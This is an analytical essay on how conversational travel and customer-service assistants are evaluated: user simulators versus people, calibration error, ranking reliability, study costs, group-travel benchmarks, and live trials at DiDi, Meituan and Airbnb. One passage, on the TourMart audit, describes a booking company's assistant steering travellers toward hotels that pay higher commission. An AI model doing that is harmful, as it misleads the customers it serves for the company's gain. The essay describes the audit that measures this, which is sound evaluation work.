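Zhou and colleagues compared the messages of people and simulators on four measures. Communication style covers features such as length and politeness. Information pattern covers how much the customer discloses and how early. Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty, and error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. Some of the differences are large:

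| Measure | Feature | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, emails and similar details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Error reaction | Turns that change the plan | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

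In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer answered the assistant's questions in fragments, such as a bare name and postcode, and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, replied in full sentences and needed three. In an airline task, the assistant looked up the wrong reservation. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one.

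Zhou and colleagues call the simulators an "easy mode" for assistants, since a customer who volunteers every detail and stays patient is easier to serve. This plausibly explains the higher scores, but the researchers didn't vary these behaviours one at a time to see which matter.

For each feature, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Each measure is the average of its features. The User-Sim Index then averages the four measures with two other scores, one for how closely task success matches and one for how closely a model's survey answers match people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of participants with each other in the same way, people scored 92.7.

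The index treats differences as equally important, though they may affect an assistant very differently. For example, frequent use of long dashes lowers the communication score but is unlikely to make booking a flight easier. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the error measure counts certain words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the assistant has just made an error.

The index can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a November paper by a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately spoiled a simulator in ten ways, such as telling it to approve broken work, giving it the wrong goal or removing its constraints. The score on the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index didn't reliably drop for any of the ten faults. Their own measures caught all ten, although they had designed both the faults and the measures. The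 tasks involved building apps and documents, so the index might do better on the customer-service conversations it was made for. But a simulated traveller who accepts a flight that lands two hours late is no use for testing, and a comparison of writing habits could easily miss the problem if the traveller writes like a person.

### Calibration error

A more direct check compares how often the assistant succeeds. Calibration error groups the tasks by difficulty and averages the gaps:

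calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |sᵢ − hᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the success rate with simulated users at difficulty level i, hᵢ is the rate with people, and wᵢ is the level's share of the tasks or conversations. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. If simulated users succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and people succeed on 80% and 40%, both averages are 60%, but the calibration error is 10 points.

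For US participants, Seshadri and colleagues found an error of 15.1 points. The gaps were largest on two groups of three tasks. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on those that succeeded in three of the five. The researchers conclude that simulated users understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones.

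Part of this pattern would appear even if GPT-4o behaved exactly like a person. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row. Some tasks at the 0% level therefore probably failed every run by chance, and would do better in any new set of conversations, whether with people or with the same simulator. This regression to the mean arises because the same five runs were used both to choose the tasks and to calculate their simulated success rates.

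The size of the effect depends on how common easy and hard tasks are. If every true success rate between 0 and 100% is equally common, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected rate of (k + 1)/7. The table also gives estimates for a set with more easy tasks, averaging 68% as the full retail set does with GPT-4o:

| Success in the five simulated runs | Expected in new simulated runs, all rates equally common | Expected in new simulated runs, more easy tasks | US participants |
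|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 19% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 57% | 62% | 39.0% |

Regression to the mean could therefore explain roughly half of the surprise on the hardest tasks, but hardly any of the shortfall on the moderate ones. That shortfall isn't conclusive either, because with only three tasks at each level, the expected rate is uncertain by about ten points, and 39.0% is about two standard deviations below it.

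If all rates are equally common, a simulator identical to people would show a calibration error of about 9 points from regression to the mean alone, and about 11 once the small number of tasks and conversations is included. The reported 15.1 points are therefore weaker evidence against simulated users than they appear. Rerunning the simulator on the chosen tasks and comparing people with those new runs would have removed the bias.

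The same problem affects another of the study's results. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt, but five new runs with the old prompt would also be expected to move about 11 tasks.

Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this bias by defining a task's difficulty as its average success over all 31 simulators. They also measured how much groups of people differ from each other:

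| Customer | Average of the four behaviour measures | Calibration error | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 91.7 | 8.1 points | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.5 | 11.9 points | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 17.2 points | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 | 9.6 points | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.3 | 8.1 points | 60.3 |

How closely a simulated user resembles a customer is evidently separate from whether it gives the assistant a realistic chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest behaviour scores but matched people's success rates as well as other people did. GPT-5.1 wrote much more like a person but was much worse at predicting those rates.

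The 8.1-point difference between groups of people is probably mostly due to chance. Each group had one conversation per task, or 33 per difficulty level if the levels were equally large. With so few, two identical groups would typically differ by roughly 6 to 9 points at each level. The study is therefore too small to show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a perfect substitute for people. Calibration error can't be smaller than the difference in overall success, so the simulators with the highest scores, 14 points above people, must have been poorly calibrated.

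### Who the simulated user stands in for

In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the assistant succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Calibration error was also higher for AAVE speakers, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers.

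Regression to the mean doesn't explain the gap in success between Standard American English and AAVE speakers, because both groups drew from the same 18 tasks. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the comparison can't show whether dialect or some other difference between the groups caused the gap. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 points, but only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part.

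Success rates among younger adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no statistically significant differences between countries. A test with a single simulated user would produce one success rate for all these groups, well above the 33.4% measured for older AAVE speakers.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

After each conversation, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study said whether the assistant had completed the task, partly completed it, failed, exceeded expectations, or been unable to help because of a policy it clearly explained. Their answers were only weakly related to the results of the end-state check.

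Of the conversations that officially failed, people judged 70.6% successful (about 127 of 180). Of those that officially passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. People were no more likely to report success when the assistant had passed than when it had failed, and they rated its efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance nearly the same in both cases.

This is probably because the customer can't see the database. If the assistant charges a silver member for two extra bags instead of one, she may leave the conversation happy and discover the mistake on her credit card bill. In the Seattle example, an assistant could book F1 with H2 and tell the traveller that everything is arranged. She would probably rate it highly until she tried to cancel the hotel. In such cases, the end-state check is more accurate than the customer's rating.

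In other cases, the customer may be the better judge. She might have accepted an alternative that the stored answer doesn't allow, or the stored answer may be one of the faulty ones. Refusals also add to the disagreement, because when the rules forbid a request, a customer can truthfully say she didn't get what she wanted even though the assistant handled the conversation properly. Of the conversations whose outcome people attributed to a clearly explained policy, 81% had officially passed.

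A travel company would therefore want an end-state score, a survey, and a check some weeks later on whether the trip worked.

When simulated customers filled in the survey themselves, their ratings differed from people's. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, which rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%. It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the assistant again. It rated the assistant lower than people did only on whether the task was complete, and the difference was slight.

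### Trying to make simulators more human

If simulators are too polite and too forthcoming, the obvious remedy is to tell them so. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. They tried it on 50 tasks:

| | People | Standard prompt | Human-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
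| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns that change the plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and the timing of information moved towards the human values, but doubt overshot them and the index fell by 6.3 points. The result comes from one prompt with one model, and the calibration error is noisy with only 50 tasks. Still, it shows that adding human traits to a prompt can make a simulator worse overall.

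A larger comparison from October 2026 supports this. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, in which the assistant succeeded 61% of the time, and repeated the tasks with newer simulators. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer with no added personality, the assistant's success rate was 9 percentage points away from its rate with people. A model judge had by far the most trouble detecting simulated customers produced by PPol, a method that evolves descriptions of users to make them more realistic, but the assistant's success rate with those customers was 22 points away from its rate with people.

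Kantharuban and Mueller's method uses recorded conversations to learn how particular people behave, then turns this into instructions for the simulator. The method reduced the gap in success from 21 points to 12 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator, but made almost no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini.

They also tested whether a simulator that imitates a particular person succeeds and fails on the same tasks as that person. The best macro-F1 score was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0.5 is the score for random guesses with the right overall success rate. A simulator may therefore get the average roughly right but be of little use for predicting which conversations will go wrong, which a company needs to know to find and fix failures.

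### Whether simulators rank assistants correctly

A traveller choosing an assistant may not care whether its success rate is 64% or 78%, as long as the test identifies the best one. The two invented simulators below show why accurate levels and accurate rankings are different things:

| | Success with people | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60% | 74% | 64% |
| Assistant B | 66% | 80% | 62% |

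With simulator X, both assistants score 14 points higher than they do with people, but B correctly comes out ahead. With simulator Y, their scores are within 4 points of those with people, but the wrong assistant scores higher.

Seshadri and colleagues had people talk only to GPT-4o, and Zhou and colleagues only to GPT-5.2, so neither study shows whether simulated users rank assistants correctly. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, but only with simulated users. The order of five simulators on their index stayed nearly the same, but this doesn't test whether simulators rank assistants as people would. In October 2026, Kantharuban and Mueller still listed human studies with several assistants as future work.

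Some evidence comes from outside customer service. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people had 909 conversations with nine assistants about maths problems or documents they wanted to write, and rated each one. Simulated users then had similar conversations, which a model judge rated. The paper's main result is a rank correlation of about 0.7 between the two sets of ratings across 27 groups, each combining an assistant with a difficulty level or type of document. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When Dou and colleagues ranked just the nine assistants, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 in maths tutoring, depending on the simulator, but only 0.17 to 0.47 in document creation.

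The weak result may be due more to the assistants being close in quality than to any fault in the simulators. In document creation, seven of the nine assistants received average ratings from people between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10, each based on 51 conversations. With differences this small, the order could easily change if other people took part, so there may have been no stable order for a simulator to reproduce. But this may not be the whole explanation, because people's ratings of the finished documents were just as close together, and the correlation there was between 0.57 and 0.90, depending on the simulator. Simulators seem able to separate good assistants from bad ones, but the evidence that they can rank several good ones is weaker.

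Two papers from 2026 had similarly mixed results. *EIBench* (2026), a test of emotional support, reports correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 between human rankings and those from two simulators. But each simulator gave a higher score to its own model, and the two assistants that people liked best ranked in the middle with both simulators.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine assistants that build apps and documents, using about 1,000 real sessions for each. The best of six simulators reached a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with that ranking, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the right order. On a combined measure of ranking and score differences, the method used in τ²-bench scored 33 out of 100, compared with 57 for the best simulator. The ranking from real sessions may also contain errors, because it relied on a model to estimate people's satisfaction from their messages.

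In one of their examples, a simulated customer wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One assistant delivered image files, and another supplied only text to paste into an image generator. The customer called both results "perfect". A simulated traveller who is as pleased with a list of hotel websites as with a confirmed room would likewise make two very different assistants look equally good.

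Simulated users have also favoured an assistant that people did not. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small general-purpose assistant in conversations with a role-playing language model. Its scores with that simulated user rose, but in a study with 283 people it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained version, no better than a tie. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1%. If a company trains a travel assistant with the same kind of simulated traveller that later tests it, the assistant's scores may similarly rise without customers noticing any improvement.

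### A thousand conversations to separate two assistants

The main reason nobody has settled the ranking question is probably cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a study needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations with each assistant. For 60% and 66%, this is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2244) / 0.0036, or about 1,000. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

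| Success rates to tell apart | Conversations per assistant |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 |
| 60% and 66% | 1,000 |
| 60% and 63% | 4,100 |

With one conversation for each of τ-bench's 165 tasks, we could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more between two assistants. Having people try both assistants on the same tasks would help, but results also vary a lot from person to person. When two people in the *SimulatorArena* study worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, only one of them found the right answer in 35% of cases.

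Dou and colleagues paid between $5.33 and $6.50 for each conversation with a person. At that price, distinguishing an assistant that completes 60% of tasks from one that completes 66% would cost about $11,000 to $13,000, and a similar study of nine assistants would cost about $50,000 to $60,000. Their simulated conversations cost about ten cents each, so the same nine assistants would cost around $900. Airline conversations with a current assistant may cost more, but simulated users would likely still be cheaper than people.

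### The case for simulators, and the limits of paid role-play

Given these costs, the realistic alternative to a simulated user is often a much smaller human study or none at all. A study with 50 people per assistant could easily rank two similar assistants wrongly by chance, while a simulator can run enough conversations to make chance unimportant. The simulator is still biased, but this does little harm to a comparison if the biases affect every assistant equally. A simulator is also useful for checking whether a software update has broken something, since both versions of the assistant can be tested with the same simulated customer.

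In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of programming assistants, four people compared simulated users with real ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of their judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But that simulator works from records of real programming sessions, and the results from PPol show that a convincing simulated customer can still produce the wrong success rate.

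Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare assistants broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. This is sensible. Given the sample sizes above, a small human check can confirm only large differences, but it would reveal an assistant that does well with patient, talkative customers and badly with those who give very short answers.

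The human results also have weaknesses. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the assistant alone for nearly half of the failures with simulated users and the user alone for 40%. In the conversations with people, they blamed the assistant alone for about a quarter of the failures, the user alone for 62%, and both for 11%.

They see the users' mistakes as the ambiguity and misunderstanding that real people bring to a conversation, and some surely are. But a participant who has just read a paragraph about somebody else's order can also forget an item because it means nothing to her, and the end-state check then counts the omission as the assistant's error. A real traveller is less likely to forget which city she is flying to. Paid role-play may therefore make people look harder to serve than they are.

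The selection of conversations could have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out participants who didn't play their part well enough or answer the survey carefully. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. The screening was reasonable, since some paid participants make little effort, but it may also have removed people who were merely terse, confused or impatient, as real customers often are.

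Participants in both studies also worked towards the goals written for the simulated users, with no money or holiday of their own at stake. A participant told to book a flight to Seattle has no reason to wonder whether Portland would be nicer, and loses nothing if the assistant books the wrong day.

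## How people plan and book real trips, and what the tests leave out

People planning their own holidays often don't know what they want until they have seen what is available. Sun, Cao and colleagues interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), and found that constraints and preferences kept emerging and changing as a plan took shape. One traveller moved her dates to catch the whale-watching season. Another saw a picture of red maple leaves while browsing ideas for Japan, and began looking for places that would still have autumn colours during her visit.

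### Wishes that emerge along the way

Some constraints come from the destination, such as seasons and timetables, and some from the traveller. Two of the travellers were returning to cities they knew, and one wanted to revisit his old haunts while the other wanted to avoid them. Other constraints come from the plan itself. One traveller mentioned a general interest in museums, received an itinerary with four museum visits in three days, and objected that this was too many.

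Sun and colleagues identify 11 things that people do with constraints and preferences while planning:

| Action | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Specifying | A traveller knows what kind of hotel she likes but can't turn it into search terms |
| Discovering | A traveller reads itineraries by people who also travelled with their parents |
| Inferring | An agent hears about a memorable meal in Paris and concludes that food matters to the client |
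| Refining | A parent rules out a restaurant on a child-friendly list after a review calls it very noisy |
| Visualising | Travellers mark children's naps and work meetings on a calendar |
| Anchoring | A traveller fixes an island visit on the second day and arranges the rest around it |
| Referencing | An agent shows a picture of the hotel's spa because the client cares about the spa |
| Evaluating | An agent tells a client that four days is too short for the Maldives |
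| Detecting conflicts | Gemini fails to warn a traveller staying in the north that a waterfall on the list is in the south |
| Curating options | An agent offers a few suitable choices instead of everything available |
| Deferring decisions | A traveller leaves restaurants open after long waits on an earlier trip |

The agents did much of this by asking questions. When a client says she likes hiking, one agent asks whether she means paved paths or dirt trails through the mountains. Another asks about memorable moments on past trips, because clients who don't know a destination can't say what they want from it. Intake forms work less well because clients often ignore them or leave them incomplete. Agents also challenge requests. One had clients who had bought tickets to Paris during the 2024 Olympics and expected to sightsee as usual.

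The travellers tried two AI tools, Google's Gemini and Tripadvisor's trip planner, and thought both produced an itinerary too soon. Tripadvisor asked about the destination, dates, companions and interests, then filled in the days. One traveller had ticked "nature" but found nothing that he considered nature, and another wondered whether she would have to start again if she thought of something else. Gemini planned leisure activities for the hours when one traveller had to attend a conference. Some travellers liked that its summaries saved them work, but one noticed that he would never have learned about a famous zoo from them. The tools rarely explained their choices, so travellers looked up the suggested places themselves.

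This is a small study, and its travellers came from the researchers' own university community. They were interviewed in summer 2024, had never planned a trip with AI before, and had only about 30 minutes with each tool. The comparison with travel agents is also uneven. Sun and colleagues chose agents with good online reviews and asked them to describe their own work, but watched the AI tools in use. Newer assistants may well ask better questions, but Deng and colleagues found many wrong choices in the first replies of 2026 models, which suggests that the problem remains.

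### A complete list, disclosed late

A simulated traveller's wishes are complete before the conversation starts, and even the changes of mind in TRIP-Bench follow a plan. Deng and colleagues took 67 tasks from UserBench and added five in which a requirement changes, but they also wrote those changes beforehand. In the interviews, however, people often formed new wishes because of the options they saw.

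In the Seattle example, suppose the traveller asks for the lowest price, then sees the earlier flight, F3, and realises she would like an afternoon in the city. If an end-state check has the $790 trip as its stored answer, it would fail an assistant that booked F3 but pass one that booked the $790 trip without ever mentioning F3.

A benchmark could include a rule that the traveller starts wanting a free afternoon once she has seen an early flight. But the right answer would then depend on what the assistant had shown her, so two assistants would no longer be solving the same problem. Fixing the traveller's wishes in advance makes a fair comparison much easier, but it leaves out part of what travel agents do.

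### Several travellers with private wishes

Most of the tests also have only one traveller. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an assistant in a group chat with several simulated travellers, each with private wishes. Its 650 tasks cover 22 kinds of group, with two to six people travelling for two to seven days. The tasks use real map data, ticket prices and anonymised user profiles, but a language model writes the individual wishes. An average of 4.2 people per task have preferences, and children under eight have none. In 77% of the tasks, at least two people's wishes conflict.

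Each simulated traveller starts by revealing one to three wishes. After that, travellers may speak only when the assistant addresses them or a plan violates a strong preference. The assistant can ask a traveller to compromise, or it can split the group for part of the trip. It has 15 to 25 rounds, depending on difficulty, and must regularly summarise what it has learned.

Meeting a strong wish earns two points and meeting a weak one earns one, while violations cost the same amounts. If uᵢ is traveller i's total, N is the size of the group and a split e divides it into Kₑ parts, then

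group utility = (Σ uᵢ − Σ (Kₑ − 1)) / N

group fairness = 100 × lowest uᵢ / highest uᵢ

In an invented example with three friends, the two measures can favour different plans:

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Ana's and Ben's choices | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8.0 | 17 |
| A compromise throughout | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 100 |
| Cleo spends a day on her own | 12 | 10 | 9 | 10.0 | 75 |

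The third plan wins on utility because splitting the group in two lowers the score by only one point in total, less than a single strong wish is worth. That may suit colleagues, but a couple on honeymoon would presumably mind a day apart more. The fairness measure compares travellers' total scores, so someone with three wishes can't score as high as someone with ten, even if the plan satisfies both completely. No model scored above 55 for fairness. Cheng, Hu and colleagues see this as an inability to treat travellers equally, but some of the gap may reflect differences in how many wishes each person has.

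These are the results for four of the nine models:

| Assistant | Wishes correctly recorded | Group utility | Group fairness | Valid plans | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 10.47 | 54.2 | 8% | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 9.66 | 52.1 | 7% | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 8.63 | 44.9 | 12% | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.1, without reasoning | 31% | 7.21 | 48.1 | 1% | 85.2 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned about twice as much as the others, but its utility was only slightly higher than Qwen3.6-Max's. A valid plan has to pass nine checks for things such as transport, lodging and complete costs. An assistant that passed each check 79% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all nine only 12% of the time, so most plans may have just a few faults. The model judge had instructions to ignore anything these checks cover, so it could give 92.3 to an assistant whose plans were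 nearly always invalid. A company that looked only at the judge's score would think the assistant was almost ready to use.

The assistant submits one final plan, and the group can't respond to it. Cheng, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that in real use people would discuss the plan and ask for changes. The lack of feedback probably matters a great deal, since DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse in TRIP-Bench when the traveller stopped reporting mistakes.

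### Preferences inferred from past behaviour

A travel company may already know a good deal about a customer before she types anything. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can work out her preferences from past clicks, favourites and bookings instead of asking. Its 2,400 tasks come with histories of about 14 actions at the easy level and 67 at the hard one.

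The requests come from the logs of a large Chinese travel platform, but the customer histories are simulated. The researchers used real logs to identify 14 common attributes of people's choices, then invented customer profiles and had Gemini 3 Flash act out each customer's behaviour. The simulated customers sometimes click on places that don't suit them, but everything they save or book matches their preferences, so an assistant can treat every booking as a sign of taste. Real bookings are less reliable evidence, because people also book the hotel their employer pays for, or the only one with a room left.

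On the hard tasks, only 0.5% of GPT-4.1's plans met every requirement. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reached 5.0% after training on similar tasks. Misjudged preferences only partly explain these low rates. Just 6.1% of the trained model's plans for hard tasks met all the common-sense requirements, such as choosing places that exist and setting a workable schedule, so even perfect knowledge of the customer could not have raised its pass rate above 6.1% without better planning. The results table also contains an error at the medium level, where it gives GPT-4.1 an overall pass rate of 7.0% although only 3.0% of its plans met the common-sense requirements.

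Cheng, Shan and colleagues also compared giving the assistant a traveller's history with having it ask questions. Without the history, a trained Qwen3-8B needed about two rounds of clarification on easy tasks and five on hard ones to do as well as it did with the history. The history could save a traveller some typing, but the pass rate was only about 5% with either method. GPT-4.1 answered the questions as the customer, so the comparison doesn't show how many questions the assistant would need to ask a real person.

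### Other sites, other days and other interests

Sun and colleagues point out that people often plan a trip over days or weeks. They read reviews, look at social media, talk to companions and come back with new questions. In the conversational tests, planning is one continuous exchange, and the simulated traveller's only source of information is the assistant. If another site sold the same room at H1 for $480 instead of $510, she would never find out. She also can't look up each recommended place to see whether it is worth visiting, as one of the interviewed travellers did.

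A traveller may have good reason to check, because hotels and airlines pay booking companies different commissions, and a company can gain by having its assistant recommend the more profitable option. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, proposes an audit to measure this, and argues that existing tools can't detect it when the advice is a sentence instead of a ranked list. Suppose H3 pays 20% commission and H1 pays 10%. The company would earn $111 from the Seattle traveller's stay at H3 and $51 from one at H1, while she would pay $45 more for H3. A test that accepts any feasible trip would pass an assistant that recommended H3. COMPASS's scoring would reflect the higher price, but its assistants have no commission to earn, so a good score there is weak evidence of how a booking company's own assistant would behave. The TourMart audit separates commercial steering from ordinary faults, such as refusals,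 but it also uses a language model as the reader of the advice.

Some tests include payment. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for finding weaknesses in AI agents, has a simulated booking site with saved payment methods and 25 tools, including tools for paying and applying promotions. An assistant can charge the wrong card there, but nobody loses money, and a simulated traveller can't feel the reluctance a person might feel about letting an assistant pay.

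Changes after booking have better coverage. τ-bench tests them for flights, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which studies how assistants cope with customers' emotions, includes a travel agency that sells package trips. Its assistant can change departure dates, rooms, extras and travellers' details, and handle cancellations and refunds. As in τ-bench, it needs the customer's consent first. Cheng, Hu and colleagues also mention TripTide, a 2025 test of how itineraries cope with disruptions. But in τ-bench, the assistant changes reservations that the builders put in the database, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier plan, such as a hotel it booked without free cancellation.

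### An assistant for business travellers

The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi has used an AI travel planner in its app for business customers since June 2025. *DeepTravel* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the planner's training and reports results on 6,224 real requests from its first three months. By the company's own figures, 82.58% of the itineraries passed. The same model passed 69 to 73% of easy invented requests and 29 to 36% of hard ones.

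The live rate is higher than the rate for even the easy invented requests. Real requests may be simpler than invented ones, but the grading also differed. Human annotators graded the live itineraries, while a model judge graded those for the invented requests. The same judge had also supplied the rewards during training, which probably gave DeepTravel an advantage over the other models in the offline comparison.

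The 82.58% is hard to interpret. According to Ning and colleagues, an itinerary passes only if it meets all seven of their criteria, but only 76.62% met the one for personal requirements. If both figures cover the same itineraries, the share that met all seven can't be higher than 76.62%. It could be as low as about 16%, based on adding up the failures on each criterion and assuming no itinerary failed more than one. The assistant did best on completeness, at 98%, and understanding the request, at 93%.

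Ning and colleagues also compared three versions of the model on 50 real requests: before training, after a first stage and after the full training. Annotators rated the later versions higher, and the share of itineraries with invented facts fell from as much as 50% to below 20%. The offline test ranked the three versions in the same order. This is some evidence that such a test can detect a large improvement, but it is little evidence about whether the test can rank two good assistants from different companies.

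In one published request, a traveller asked for a trip from Suzhou to a conference centre in Wuhan on 26 June, with a hotel near the river, and mentioned in the first message that they had to arrive before 15:00. A single example can't show what is typical, but logs like DiDi's could be used to set how often simulated travellers disclose such details. The report doesn't include how many of the itineraries led to a booking, or at what point people gave up.

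### From offline scores to paid orders

Meituan, a Chinese company that sells food delivery, travel and other local services, has published more about what customers did. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (Meituan LongCat Interaction Team, 2025) describes an assistant that handles problems after a purchase. By the company's figures, the assistant lowered one satisfaction measure by 27.53% and raised another by 25.51%. Both changes count as improvements, but the report doesn't explain what either one measures.

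In a comparison of two ways of phrasing the assistant's replies, the share of problems solved was 46.6% in a control group and 52.0% with rewritten replies. Each group had about 13,300 conversations. For after-sales problems, the shares were 38.1% and 54.5%. The two groups may not have been equivalent, because one had 3,589 conversations about order fulfilment and the other had 2,301. That difference is far too large to be chance if the company assigned customers at random and classified their problems in the same way.

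The same report ranks 12 language models on an offline test drawn largely from real customer conversations. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 came first and Meituan's LongCat third. The models worked without tools or access to Meituan's systems, and the company gives live results only for its own assistant. So the results don't show whether Doubao-Seed-1.6 would have solved more customers' problems.

A later trial at Meituan comes closer to linking offline and live results. *ATLAS: Dual-Horizon Diagnostic Evaluation for Tool-Use Agents in Meituan Xiaotuan* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in Xiaotuan, a local-services assistant that the company says has at least a million users a day. The system is unrelated to Google's ATLAS. It checks each stage of the assistant's work, including whether it understood the request, whether the places it recommends exist,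 and whether it remembers corrections from earlier requests. Some of the checks use rules, and model judges provide another 41 measures.

The researchers used some of these scores to train a new version of the assistant, with the same underlying model and tools as the old one. The new version first did better on the offline scores. People then compared the two versions on 1,000 real requests, without knowing which was which. The share of relevant recommendations was 6.2 percentage points higher for the new version, and the share of answers with a serious invented claim was 6.9 points lower. Finally, in August 2026, Meituan ran a 14-day trial that split users at random, with nearly two million in each group:

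| Measure | Change with the new version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers read through | +2.84% | +2.27% to +3.38% |
| Sessions abandoned within five seconds | −1.29% | −1.45% to −1.19% |
| Paid orders | +6.13% | +2.89% to +8.67% |
| Value of paid orders | +4.51% | −1.41% to +10.43% |

This is good evidence that offline scores can guide a real improvement. The number of orders clearly rose, while the increase in their total value could be due to chance. But these are relative changes, so they don't show what share of conversations ended in an order. The report also has no separate figures for travel. And more orders are not necessarily better for customers, who may later cancel or regret them.

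The offline scores in this trial also differ from those of a travel benchmark. They came from real requests, without simulated travellers, and were based on the company's own standards. The researchers adjusted the judges as tools and business rules changed. GroupTravelBench includes a comparison labelled "online", in which four assistants scored almost the same with live tools as with recorded data, but both conditions used the same simulated travellers. None of these reports checks whether assistants that rank higher on a travel benchmark lead to more completed trips.

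### How small a real improvement can be

Airbnb's trials show what such a check would involve, although they tested search features and not assistants. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026) reports what happened when the company changed the filters it suggests to people looking for a place to stay. Searches with filters rose by 9.8%, but bookings that guests didn't cancel rose by only 0.28%. Judging a feature by how much people use it can therefore greatly overstate its effect on bookings. Leaving out cancelled bookings also makes sense because it removes some of the sales that customers later regretted.

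Even a small increase in bookings is valuable to Airbnb. *Applying Embedding-Based Retrieval to Airbnb Search* (2026) reports that three successive versions of a new search system raised bookings by a combined 0.31%, which was a large part of the team's goal for the year.

Detecting such a small change takes a very large number of searches. Suppose 5% of searches end in a booking and a better system raises that rate by a relative 0.28%, to 5.014%. The test would need about 38 million searches in each group, by the formula used earlier for comparing two assistants. A large booking site can collect that many, but a university or a small travel company can't. They could still detect a larger difference, such as a rise in the booking rate from 5% to 6%, with about 8,200 searches in each group.
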